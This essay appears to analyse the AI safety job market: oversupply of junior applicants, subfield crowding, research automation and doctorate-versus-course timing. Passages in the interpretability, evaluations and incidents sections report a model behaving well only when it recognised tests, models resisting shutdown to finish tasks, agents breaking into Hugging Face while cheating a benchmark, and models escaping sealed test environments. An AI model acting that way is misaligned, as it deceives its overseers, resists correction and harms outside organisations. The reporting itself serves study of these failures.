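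According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, applications to be a mentor grow 2.2-fold a year and applications to be a fellow 1.8-fold, while the number of researchers in the field grows only 1.25-fold. The essay concludes that the field needs more organisations and people to found them. The low end of the hoped-for growth is tenfold in eight years, but the present rate would give only about sixfold. More founders would create posts if donors paid for them, and so would existing employers if they filled their vacancies faster.

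The evidence fits a surplus of junior applicants and of experienced people from other fields, alongside a shortage of people whom employers already trust to lead research. This is a mismatch, though the applicants are not always at fault. A mismatch does not correct itself as a surplus does in the cobweb model, because employers keep reporting a shortage and the advice to enter the field continues, however long the queue of applicants becomes.

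### Three checks for a cobweb

A cobweb requires entry to rise after news of a shortage, each entrant's chances of getting a job to then fall because so many came, and entry to drop later.

Entry did rise after the calls for people. The queues of 2018–19 followed the talk of a talent gap, and applications to MATS rose more than twentyfold between 2022 and 2025. But the calls may not fully explain the rise. ChatGPT got many people talking about the dangers of AI, and the interviewees said that cuts in government, charities and large technology firms had left experienced people looking for work. People who enter because they lost a job elsewhere are not responding to a shortage in AI safety. Naomi Saphra, who studies the internal workings of models at Harvard, told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" and that academia "is not hurting for students", which suggests that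 doctoral study is growing too.

Each entrant's chances fell by one measure, the MATS admission rate, which dropped from a third of applicants in 2022 to about one in 17 in 2026, although the fall has slowed or stopped since 2025. That rate measures competition for training, but a cobweb depends on the job prospects of people who have finished training. The main evidence on those prospects is what MATS reports about its own alumni, whose headline placement rate has slipped from about 80% to 75%. The 670 applications show how crowded one job was in 2026, but there is no 2022 figure to compare them with. The check is therefore met for places on programmes but remains open for jobs.

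Entry has not dropped. Each summer cohort at MATS has drawn more completed applications than the last, and the programme has moved to three cohorts a year in response to demand. Some people do give up, but so far newcomers have more than replaced them. Seven of the interviewed professionals could no longer keep trying, five had turned to building their own projects, and leaders of training programmes had advised others to look elsewhere.

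Applications to MATS rose about fivefold between summer 2022 and summer 2023, even though FTX, one of the field's largest donors, collapsed in that period. If applicants had been responding to the number of jobs, growth would at least have paused. Either they were responding to other news, such as the release of ChatGPT, or a fellowship looked more attractive when jobs were scarce.

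## Which AI safety subfields look overcrowded?

A crowded field can still be short of particular people, because someone who can take a neural network apart may be of little use to a ministry that is drafting a law. The only public count that divides AI safety jobs by subfield seems to be Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Adding up his entries by category gives these figures for September 2025:

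| Subfield | Full-time equivalents | Of these, at organisations founded since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 223 | 111 |
| Interpretability | 122 | 65 |
| Evaluations | 100 | 100 |
| Theory and agent foundations | 12 | 1 |

These figures are rough. McAleese put each organisation in a single category, so all 40 people he counts at Anthropic fall under interpretability, although the company does other safety research. Google DeepMind's interpretability team falls under miscellaneous research. The last column shows where new employers appeared but not how fast older ones grew.

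### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers can see all the billions of numbers a model uses, but nobody chose them by hand or knows what most of them mean. Mechanistic interpretability, the best-known branch, aims to work out from these numbers how a model reaches its answers.

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that he would expect the subfield to be "disproportionately oversubscribed". He said its puzzles appeal to technically minded people and newcomers have better teaching materials than in younger areas such as AI control, which designs safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get round them. In a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked that universities took it up because students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and there was free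 pizza.

Newcomers can start quickly. They need little computing power because they can download an open model and experiment on it without training one. Nanda says the useful mathematics amounts to linear algebra and the basics of probability, information theory and optimisation. He mentors about eight MATS fellows every six months. Someone could therefore finish a first project within a year of choosing the subfield, but would need much longer to learn to lead research.

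The number of posts has grown quickly too. Seven of the ten organisations that McAleese lists under interpretability started in 2023 or later, and they employ just over half of the listed staff. The largest of the seven are Goodfire, with 29 staff, and Transluce, with 15, and two have only two people each. Wiblin says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Some of those hundreds must be students and academics outside McAleese's list, but both figures are too rough for the difference between them to measure a surplus.

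In 2025 Nanda's team cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders, which also changed what newcomers had reason to learn. Much of the subfield had been working on sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped that each feature would match an idea that a person could recognise. The team spent much of 2024 on the technique, but cut back after Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested it on detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar types of prompt. By April 2025 they had found that it did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers that look for one concept directly in the model's internal activity. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simple methods also did about as well on several other tasks where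 sparse autoencoders had looked promising.

By the start of December the team had also given up complete reverse engineering of models as its main goal. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that progress towards it had been disappointing and that most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length or act on their own. The team now chooses a concrete safety problem, tries the simplest methods first and measures whether they work. Nanda set out the new approach in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

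The team's main example is from Anthropic, whose alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misbehaviour. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to recognising a test, and when they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite all the work researchers had put into them.

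Google DeepMind's team described a change in its members' work and invited other researchers to join them, so this was not a cut in posts. But the change made some recent training less valuable. A doctoral student who chose sparse autoencoders for a thesis in 2024 might finish in 2029, four years after a leading team stopped investing heavily in them, while a fellow who learned the technique in 2024 could have moved on within months. Even before the December announcement, Nanda said that some people were still doing work that had been popular three years earlier and that he no longer considered very productive, such as interpreting small models that perform simple algorithms. Newcomers can therefore follow outdated advice about methods even when the advice about jobs is accurate.

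The change need not leave many people with skills they can't use. Google DeepMind argues that the subfield's skills, such as working with a model's internals and testing hypotheses about its behaviour, are useful in other kinds of safety research. The team still considers sparse autoencoders good for discovering things in a model that nobody was looking for, but it questioned whether they were useful enough to justify so much of the subfield's effort.

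*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when researchers judge every project against simple methods that ignore a model's internals, the projects that beat those methods survive, whether or not they explain anything. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers associated with them. If he is right about the cause, newcomers have been following a few companies and donors, and there would be a demand shock if those few changed their minds.

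Nanda describes interpretability as oversubscribed relative to other subfields, but he still wants more talented people in it and thinks he would be much less effective elsewhere. He advises people with no strong preference to choose a more neglected subfield. His impression carries some weight because he trains and recruits people in interpretability, but there seems to be no public count of applicants or papers to check it against. The most useful number would be the share of people finishing interpretability fellowships and doctorates who have a job in the subfield a year later. A fall in that share from one year to the next would be evidence of overshoot.

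### Evaluations

Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for tendencies such as deceiving their users. McAleese lists three evaluation organisations, all dating from 2023: Britain's AI Security Institute, with 50 technical staff, METR, with 31, and Apollo Research, with 19. The rise from nothing to 100 posts overstates the growth, because METR began as a project inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and McAleese doesn't separately count people who test models inside AI companies. The only later figure is METR's staff of 35 in summer 2026, four more than McAleese's estimate.

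Most of these posts exist because a government or a donor decided to pay for them, and METR's founder considers people harder to find than money. Some people in the field think it has enough evaluations organisations, though not enough evaluators. One reader of the essay on founders warned newcomers against starting a fifth evaluations company when nobody was working on more neglected problems.

Some of this work takes little special training. When tests suggested that models were resisting being shut down, Nanda's team read one model's written reasoning. According to that reasoning, the model could not finish its assigned ten mathematics problems if someone switched it off. The researchers added a line to the prompt saying that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, and the resistance disappeared. Nanda told Wiblin that people outside the large companies could do this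 kind of research on open models.

Some evaluations need people who can look inside a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise tests, so its good behaviour in them proved little until interpretability researchers intervened on its internals. Surplus interpretability researchers could therefore relieve a shortage of evaluators within months. If people move between the two subfields this easily, neither is likely to have a long boom and bust of its own.

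The number of people who want these jobs is unknown. METR may be like the employers described earlier, who received hundreds of applications and still left posts open. To tell a shortage from a mismatch, a researcher would need to know how many people applied for each evaluations vacancy since 2023 and how many of them the employer thought good enough to hire.

### Theory and agent foundations

Theorists try to understand advanced AI through mathematics and argument instead of experiments on current models. Those who work on agent foundations ask what it means for a system to have goals, and how a system much more capable than people would reason and make decisions. The subject grew out of the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago. According to Transformer, many of today's most prominent researchers say his writings, including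 his *Harry Potter* fan fiction, helped persuade them to join the field. They were responding to an argument, and probably few of them considered how many jobs were available.

Theory jobs have no standard training route, and nobody has published figures on how long people take to get one. Many theorists need advanced mathematics, so people who don't already know it will probably need several years. Leaving theory may also be harder than moving from interpretability to evaluations, because much of a theorist's mathematics may go unused elsewhere. Nanda's list of useful mathematics for interpretability, for example, is short and elementary by a theorist's standards.

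Employment in AI safety theory fell sharply in 2024. McAleese lists 18 posts at four agent-foundations organisations, ten of them at MIRI, whose technical research he says closed that year. That left eight posts, at Dovetail Research, CORAL and Orthogonal. Including the four theorists at the Alignment Research Center, theory as a whole went from 22 posts to 12. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, which McAleese lists with ten people under miscellaneous technical research, closed in the same year.

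These closures do not look like the result of a surplus of people, since a surplus makes posts easier to fill and gives an employer no reason to close. MIRI's leaders had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before dangerous systems arrived, so they turned to policy and public communication. MIRI reappears in McAleese's list of non-technical organisations, with five people in advocacy. At Oxford, the philosophy faculty froze the Future of Humanity Institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

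A loss of funders' confidence does not explain the closures well either. At MIRI the leaders themselves lost confidence in the research, and in Oxford the university was the obstacle. Donors may still have influenced the decline by funding other things. In the debate over *AI safety undervalues founders*, one commenter argued that safety nonprofits have no customers, so they get their feedback mainly from funders, AI companies and the opinions of people in the San Francisco Bay Area. Such a system would hurt theorists more than most, because their results are hard to test.

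Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme, wrote in the same debate that its mentors and research topics had also become less theoretical and more empirical. One commenter accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real technical problems. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two mentors, both well supported by another programme. He said that the decision had been difficult and that MATS had consulted a selection committee and former fellows. The commenter later called the original criticism low-effort and praised how MATS had handled the decision, but still thought the programme favoured the wrong research.

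A student who began preparing for a career in theory in 2020 would have found about half the posts gone by 2024, and no forecast based on the number of other students could have predicted this. The subfield is so small that one organisation's decision can remove almost half of its jobs, and changes that large would hide a cobweb cycle. To find out whether theory also has a surplus of workers, a researcher would need to know where the people who left MIRI and Oxford went, and how many people apply when Dovetail or the Alignment Research Center hires.

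### Governance

Governance includes research on laws and standards, lobbying, advice to governments, and AI companies' internal rules. Half of the posts counted, 111 of 223, are at organisations founded since 2023. The European AI Office, with 50 people, and the British institute, with 25 governance staff, account for two thirds of those 111. The count probably includes people who work on AI safety only part of the time, since some of the listed institutes study technology more broadly.

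McAleese found that 45 researchers used the label "AI governance" on Google Scholar in 2022, and more than 300 did in 2025. Some of the newcomers to the label will have studied technology policy for years and adopted it when it became popular, so the number of new entrants to the field is smaller than the increase.

The time needed to enter governance varies greatly. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* explains that some government posts require a law or policy degree, a particular citizenship or a security clearance, and that employers often expect a government internship. American policy jobs are mostly in Washington, and European ones are mostly in Brussels. Governance therefore has several job markets, and a surplus of qualified people in one country may not relieve a shortage in another.

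*Talent Constraints* counts 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy, and offers a guess that several hundred fellows finish them each year. McAleese estimates that 489 people work in non-technical AI safety. Growth of 30% in a year would add about 150 posts, or one for about every three fellows who finish. But many fellows may take government or company jobs outside McAleese's list, and departures open up posts too. At least a few of the fellowships admitted fewer people than they had room for, which suggests that some applicants did not meet their requirements.

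Employers seem to want people with both technical and policy knowledge, and people with long experience of politics. The data behind this are unpublished, and the most detailed public account of governance employers' needs dates from 2023. A fellowship of a few months cannot give someone long political experience, so a shortage of people who have it could continue even with many junior applicants.

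Government demand can change quickly, as it did in the United States. The US set up its AI Safety Institute in late 2023, and a student who began a two-year policy degree that autumn would have had good reason to expect more federal posts. In January 2025 President Trump froze hiring for most federal civilian jobs, and the freeze was still in force when that student graduated in the summer. The institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and McAleese puts its governance staff at ten in 2025. The interviewees described earlier reported that government cuts also led experienced people to apply for AI safety jobs.

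No public series seems to show how many AI policy posts the federal government filled or abolished in 2025 and 2026. The centre's headcount every few months and the number of AI policy vacancies that federal agencies advertised would partly fill this gap. Without them, the freeze is good evidence of a demand shock but not of its size.

New laws could also create demand if they require AI companies to hire outside auditors. Laws usually take effect some time after they pass, so students could foresee much of this demand, as future teachers can from the number of children already born. The laws might not create many jobs. If a law covered ten companies, each company needed two audits a year, and each audit took six people three months, the work would fill 30 full-time jobs, fewer than the British institute already has in evaluations. Existing evaluators could do much of this work, so companies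 that needed auditors might hire them from METR and Apollo instead of hiring new graduates. The numbers in this example are invented, and a better calculation would need estimates of how many companies each law covers and how many days of work an audit takes.

### Researchers, founders and operations staff

A separate complaint is that training programmes produce too many researchers and too few founders, managers and operations staff, who handle work such as hiring, contracts and finance. A 2025 forum essay argued this after about 30 hours of research. Its author had completed a selective pre-university fellowship, then spent six months applying unsuccessfully to others. The essay counted more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships. Only three were for people who did not want to do research, and none of those three accepted more than 2% of applicants.

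According to the essay, this filter loses people who would be excellent at something else. Someone who just misses a place on a research fellowship might be among the best 1% at government work or advocacy. The fellowships also make research look like the only way into the field, and give their graduates an advantage even for jobs that involve no research. For a job managing people, the essay predicts that employers would prefer a researcher who did MATS and became a manager over an experienced manager from a technology company who discovered AI safety mid-career, because MATS looks like proof of commitment.

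An experienced hiring manager replied with a different reason for preferring the researcher, saying that a researcher could learn to be an adequate manager but a manager without a technical background could not learn enough to decide which research mattered. A former civil servant agreed, having once taught mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective-altruist organisation and seen all the students drop out. But the hiring manager conceded that employers understand what doing well at MATS means. Of four good hires who had looked less committed on paper, two or three might have been rejected if the person reading their CVs had not realised what made them stand out.

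These replies concern people who manage research, and operations is different. *Talent Constraints* reports that organisations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, but that people who run programmes or look after staff need to know it well. Openings for generalists seem to attract hundreds of applicants, few of whom meet employers' expectations. A commenter on the 2025 essay suggested that employers rarely train beginners for this work because poor operations can damage the whole organisation, whereas a weak research project usually wastes only a mentor's time.

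The surplus of junior researchers may result from the shortage of managers. An organisation that cannot find a head of operations may be unable to hire several researchers it could otherwise afford. Experienced researchers who could supervise juniors are also scarce, so employers choose only juniors who can work alone. If one research manager can supervise five juniors, a shortage of 20 managers means 100 fewer junior posts, and another 100 junior fellows would only add to the number of people looking for work. *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines (+ Interactive Visual!)* attributes the problem to an "employment marketplace failure" that leaves skilled people unmatched in a field that ought to be growing fast.

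The case for more founders is weaker. In the November 2025 essay, Kidd argued that AI safety gives researchers more status, pay and access to advisers than it gives people who start organisations, and that career guides and podcasts reinforce this. One critic said that anyone who only wants the field to grow can join a large employer such as Anthropic, which can take on many people. The same critic feared that young founders would build training tasks for AI companies and so make the danger worse. Kidd knew of only two companies from the AI safety field that build such tasks, compared with about 150 organisations that promote AI safety. Others said that founders have to make hard judgements without a mentor, so people should work in the field before starting an organisation.

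*Talent Constraints* found no solid evidence of too few founders. Its author guesses that people start a few tens of AI safety organisations a year, perhaps only a few of which have much effect, and does not know of any incubator (a programme that helps people start organisations) that has reported a lack of promising applicants. Testing Kidd's claim would require knowing how many fundable proposals incubators and donors receive each year and how many they turn down for lack of money. If many good proposals go unfunded, the field is short of money or of grantmakers. A shortage of grantmakers is plausible, since only 30 to 60 worldwide work on AI safety, and some say they pass over promising opportunities because they don't have time.

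Security is a clearer gap in training. Nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on 80,000 Hours' job board required information-security skills, but very few programmes teach them to people entering AI safety. In operations and fieldbuilding, a new residency for generalists and a fieldbuilding track at MATS have begun to fill the gap. These programmes can produce junior staff within months, so junior generalists could soon be queuing for jobs as junior researchers do. Senior managers take years to gain experience, so if employers' complaints of a shortage lead many people to start on that path now, they will all be ready at about the same time. A cobweb cycle therefore seems more likely in management than in most of the research subfields, although nobody has counted the people working towards management jobs.

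| Kind of work | Signal that draws people in | Time to enter | Trend in posts | Trend in entrants | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Appealing puzzles, good teaching materials, interest from leading companies | Months, but years to lead research | Up, with over half at organisations founded since 2023 | Up from a handful to hundreds in five years, with no count of applicants | No data to confirm a suspected overshoot |
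| Evaluations | New government and nonprofit employers | Probably months | Up from near zero before 2023 | No data | Shortage by one employer's account, otherwise no data |
| Theory and agent foundations | Writing about the dangers of advanced AI | Probably years | Down by almost half in 2024 | No data | Demand shock |
| Governance | New government institutes and laws | Months to several years | Up in Britain and the EU since 2023, no count for the US in 2025–26 | Up, with several hundred fellows a year | Demand shock in the US, no data elsewhere |
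| Operations and management | Employers' complaints, few training programmes | Months for junior posts, years for senior ones | No data | Hundreds of applicants for many junior posts | Shortage of experienced staff |

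## What if the need for safety researchers changes before training ends?

In a cobweb, students create the surplus themselves, so an accurate count of the people in training would help prevent it. A count cannot help when the number of posts changes for other reasons. Suppose 100 students start a five-year doctorate because employers expect to need 100 researchers, and everyone can see that exactly 100 have enrolled. If AI systems take over half of the work before the students finish, 50 graduates will have no post. If governments instead start to demand twice as much testing, 100 posts will stay empty.

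Changes in the need for safety researchers are demand shocks, like the collapse of FTX, and long training makes them worse because more can change before anyone graduates. The AI systems that safety researchers study may also learn to do the research, a kind of shock that most professions have only begun to face.

### Research that agents can do

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when someone who applied for an American doctorate in autumn 2026 would be about six months into the programme.

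By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People still set the priorities, and agents do very little high-level planning. People had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents seem to have replaced people most clearly in technical support. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

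In an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to do safety research. They chose ten faults in language models, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small open model, trained it for about half an hour and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. It then tried again, and could build on the other agents' results. The researchers hid one benchmark from the agents to check whether a fix worked more widely, and they rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

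The agents' top-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas, which together covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, and the humans closed 20%.

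Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it. The strongest researchers at leading companies might also have done better than the 28. The study covers only faults that a benchmark or an automated audit can measure, and its check on general abilities was loose enough to let through drops of 9.5 to 12 points on a test of following instructions.

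The study still gives some idea of which jobs are most at risk. A junior researcher might try many variations on known methods against a fixed test, and the agents cost about $4 an hour, while the human participants were paid $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. The researchers suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine them. Someone would still have to notice faults that have no benchmark yet, which is closer to the work of the research leads employers already struggle to find.

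Even if AI agents take over many tasks, the number of jobs may not fall. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in May 2026, Benjamin Todd compared AI with cash machines, which roughly halved the number of tellers each bank branch needed. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose for another 20 years, until customers moved to online banking. Todd expects the parts of AI research that agents cannot do to become more valuable until agents can do nearly all of it.

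Whether AI safety follows this pattern depends on how much more research employers would pay for if each researcher got more done. METR, with about 30 projects waiting, would probably keep hiring. A nonprofit with a fixed budget might not, because agents cost money too. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using over $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. That is enough to employ another person at many organisations.

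Todd also expects many organisations to employ fewer junior workers and slightly more managers, each overseeing many agents. In AI safety, this would cut the junior posts, which have the longest queues of applicants, and add management posts, which employers find hardest to fill. New fellows could find fewer openings even if the field as a whole kept growing.

### Demand from incidents and audits

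Incidents involving AI agents have also given companies new reasons to employ safety staff. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Claude models also got out of test environments that Anthropic had meant to seal off and entered the real systems of outside organisations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, documented the first incident and that METR is investigating the second.

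Anthropic concluded that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for such behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has been preparing to become such an evaluator, but Anthropic's account of its own audits supports the argument.

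Companies have begun to act on the idea, though the first teams are small. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The METR team has six people, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR's other staff cannot see the team's work, even if they work with Anthropic on something else, so an evaluator may need a separate team for each company.

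OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers them credible but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Anthropic has arrangements with three more evaluators. If each of the seven arrangements employed six people, they would provide 42 jobs in a year when at least 2,000 people should finish fellowships.

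Money for safety work could matter more. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, which is $400 million a year between them. A quarter of that annual sum would fund 250 new posts at $400,000 each, nearly as many as the field adds in a year by the estimate given earlier. The quarter and the $400,000 are invented, and some of the money may pay for computing or existing staff. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, is leading its work for Anthropic, so consultants who never trained for AI safety may fill some of the jobs.

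AI companies made these arrangements voluntarily and could end them. State laws that require outside audits would make the demand harder to withdraw, but they might create few jobs, as the earlier example showed. A legislature could also change the rules several times before a doctoral student finished.

Incidents create demand for safety researchers too quickly for long training to meet it. Only three months passed between the attack on Hugging Face and the METR team's start at Anthropic. A three-month course would fit into that time, but Anthropic wants evaluators who are experts in testing the most advanced models, including how such tests can mislead. So in the short run, most of the new jobs will go to people who trained before anyone knew about the incidents.

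### A doctorate or a three-month course

Some forecasters expect AI to automate research within a few years, while others expect this to take decades. Jack Clark of Anthropic sees a 60% chance that AI research and development will be automated by the end of 2028, as Todd mentioned in the interview. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares other forecasts with his own. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has a median date of 2030 for AI that can match or beat the best human experts at almost any kind of mental work. Ord's median is 2038 for "transformative AI", which he defines as AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and is powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong. Ege Erdil, a cofounder of the research organisation Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

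These forecasts concern different events, and people might still do useful safety research after any of them. For a rough comparison, suppose that demand for human researchers ends on the forecast date. One person starts a five-year doctorate in late 2026 and finishes at the end of 2031. Another takes a three-month course and starts work in January 2027.

| If demand ends at the close of | Forecast behind the date | Years of work after the course | Years of work after the doctorate | How much more useful each year the doctorate must make someone |
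|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Clark, 60% chance by then | 2 | 0 | no amount is enough |
| 2030 | Kokotajlo's median | 4 | 0 | no amount is enough |
| 2038 | Ord's median | 12 | 7 | 1.7 times |
| 2045 | Erdil's median | 19 | 14 | 1.4 times |

The table is unfair to both routes. It assumes that the course leads straight to a job, although hundreds of people may apply for each post, and it leaves out what people learn at work. It also leaves out what doctoral students achieve before they graduate, although they may publish useful research within a year or two. A British doctorate would finish a year or two earlier and could leave a little time for work even if demand ended in 2030.

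Treating a median as a deadline is a bigger mistake. Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance that his milestone arrives during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029. He gives 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. If the 35% is spread evenly over its four years, the chance that AI reaches the milestone before the doctoral student finishes is about 54%. The student would have about a 46% chance of graduating first, even though the table shows no working years for them under Kokotajlo's median.

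A better comparison uses the same probabilities to estimate years of work. If the milestone arrives on average in the middle of the period in question, and we ignore any work after January 2037, the person who took the course can expect about 5.1 years of work and the doctoral graduate about 1.6. To match the course, the doctorate would have to make someone roughly three times as useful each year, which is difficult but possible. Ignoring work after 2037 biases the comparison against the doctorate, because its benefits come later.

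The penalty is much smaller on Ord's forecast. He sees about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He was writing about books, but the same reasoning applies to a doctorate. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain their best option about half the time after they allow for AI progress.

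Ord thinks that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, so work done early may count for more. In some cases he expects this to outweigh the risk of finishing too late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, recommends estimating separately how likely each scenario is and how much difference one's work would make in it. Someone could then prepare for fast progress while thinking it unlikely, or expect fast progress but conclude that they could do more good if progress were slow.

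### Advice for an uncertain date

Todd told 80,000 Hours that he considers three scenarios. In the first, companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and AI that can do most jobs follows in about 2028 to 2030. In the second, bottlenecks delay automated AI research until the early 2030s. In the third, computing power becomes too expensive to keep increasing and progress stalls, perhaps for decades.

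His advice on which scenario to prepare for depends on career stage. New university students might not graduate before the fastest scenario happened, whereas someone who had spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. Young people may therefore do better to bet on the second scenario, while established people, who have less to gain from more preparation, can focus on the first. The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* summarises his advice as asking when your own impact will peak instead of when the most powerful AI will arrive.

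People who want to move quickly can follow what Todd calls a standard playbook. They take a short course, choose a type of work, and ask people at organisations they might join what would make them a strong candidate in three months. Then they apply widely and, if they have time, complete a project they can show to employers. He admits that many of the jobs are very competitive, and suggests that those who get no offers spend one or two years in a start-up, in government or on another cause, learning skills that AI safety needs. This fallback protects people better against demand shocks than narrow training does, because they can use the skills elsewhere if the safety jobs never appear. *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (Super Data Science, 2026) gives his related advice to keep moving to whatever bottleneck AI cannot yet clear.

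Ord's main objection is to planning around a single date. He thinks professionals working on AI risk have hedged strongly against early transformative AI and may even be "actively betting" on it, though he is unsure because nobody can see all the work being done. He believes his community probably undervalues work that takes years to produce results, such as doctorates, training students and founding new research fields. He also objects to assuming that progress will be slow. In Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord stresses that uncertainty does not allow people to pick whichever date suits them, and Wiblin reports that he cannot rule out transformative AI within nine months.

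A student who chooses a doctorate is also betting that progress will be slower, and that choice is harder to reverse. Someone who takes a three-month course and then sees progress slow down can still start a doctorate, a year or so later than they might have. A doctoral student who sees progress speed up can leave, but will have spent longer on training that may not have prepared them for the available jobs. This favours the short route for people who are undecided, but less so for those with an offer from a good supervisor, since the offer may not come again.

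A choice that is sensible for one undecided person may cause trouble if thousands make it. Suppose advisers persuade most newcomers to avoid doctorates because AI may soon automate research, but AI progress then turns out to be slow. Short courses would immediately become more crowded, and employers in the early 2030s would have fewer doctoral graduates to hire. Doctoral enrolment might look like the low point of a cobweb cycle, but students would have stayed away because of a forecast about AI, not because earlier graduates were struggling to find work.

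## Who pays when too many people train, and is that always bad?

*New talent is coming to AI safety* gives the example of 500 people who each spend four hours applying for one post. They put in 2,000 hours, and only four of those hours lead to a job. It adds that even if 90% of the applications were AI-generated and took almost no effort, the other 50 would still take 200 hours of serious work. The applicants give up that time, while the employer may get a better hire.

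MacKinlay (2025), in *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, asked when this exchange is worthwhile for the applicant and for the field. The essay is the first version of the one on the "career-advice economy" mentioned earlier, and it covers people who leave a job to apply to existing AI safety organisations. With some changes, its reasoning also applies to people who train for years.

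### One person's gamble

MacKinlay's example is Alice, a software engineer in her mid-thirties who donates about a tenth of her income. She is thinking of living on savings for six months while she applies for AI safety jobs. Whether that is worth doing depends on five numbers:

- c is the cost to her of a year spent searching.
- a is the number of suitable openings a year.
- p is her chance of an offer from each application.
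- S is how much better off she would be each year in the new job, counting pay, donations and the good she thinks the work does, all in dollars.
- d is the rate at which she discounts the future.

A year of searching produces a × p offers on average, and each offer is worth S/d, the total value of gaining S every year. The search pays if a × p × S/d is greater than c, so her break-even chance per application is

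p = (c × d) / (a × S).

In MacKinlay's example, searching costs Alice $50,000 a year, and the new job would cost her $78,000 a year in lost pay and donations. We also assume that she sees 24 openings a year, discounts at one third (roughly as if the work will matter for three years) and values the good she would do at $100,000 a year. These three assumptions fit the results he reports. S is then $22,000 a year, and the break-even chance is 3.2% per application. At that chance, trying would be reasonable even though 12 applications in six months would give her only about a 32% chance of at least one offer.

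The answer depends heavily on how much she values the work. If she values it at $150,000 a year, she would break even with an 11% chance of success over the six months. If she values it at less than $78,000, she should not move even if she were certain to get the job.

MacKinlay's $25,000 estimate for the cost of searching seems low. Alice donates $18,000 a year, so her pay must be about $180,000, and six months without it would cost her and her charities about $99,000. At that cost, she would need roughly an 80% chance of an offer. He also assumes that she can return to her old job if she fails, which he admits is optimistic, and that each application is an independent chance, although someone who is wrong for one job is often wrong for the next.

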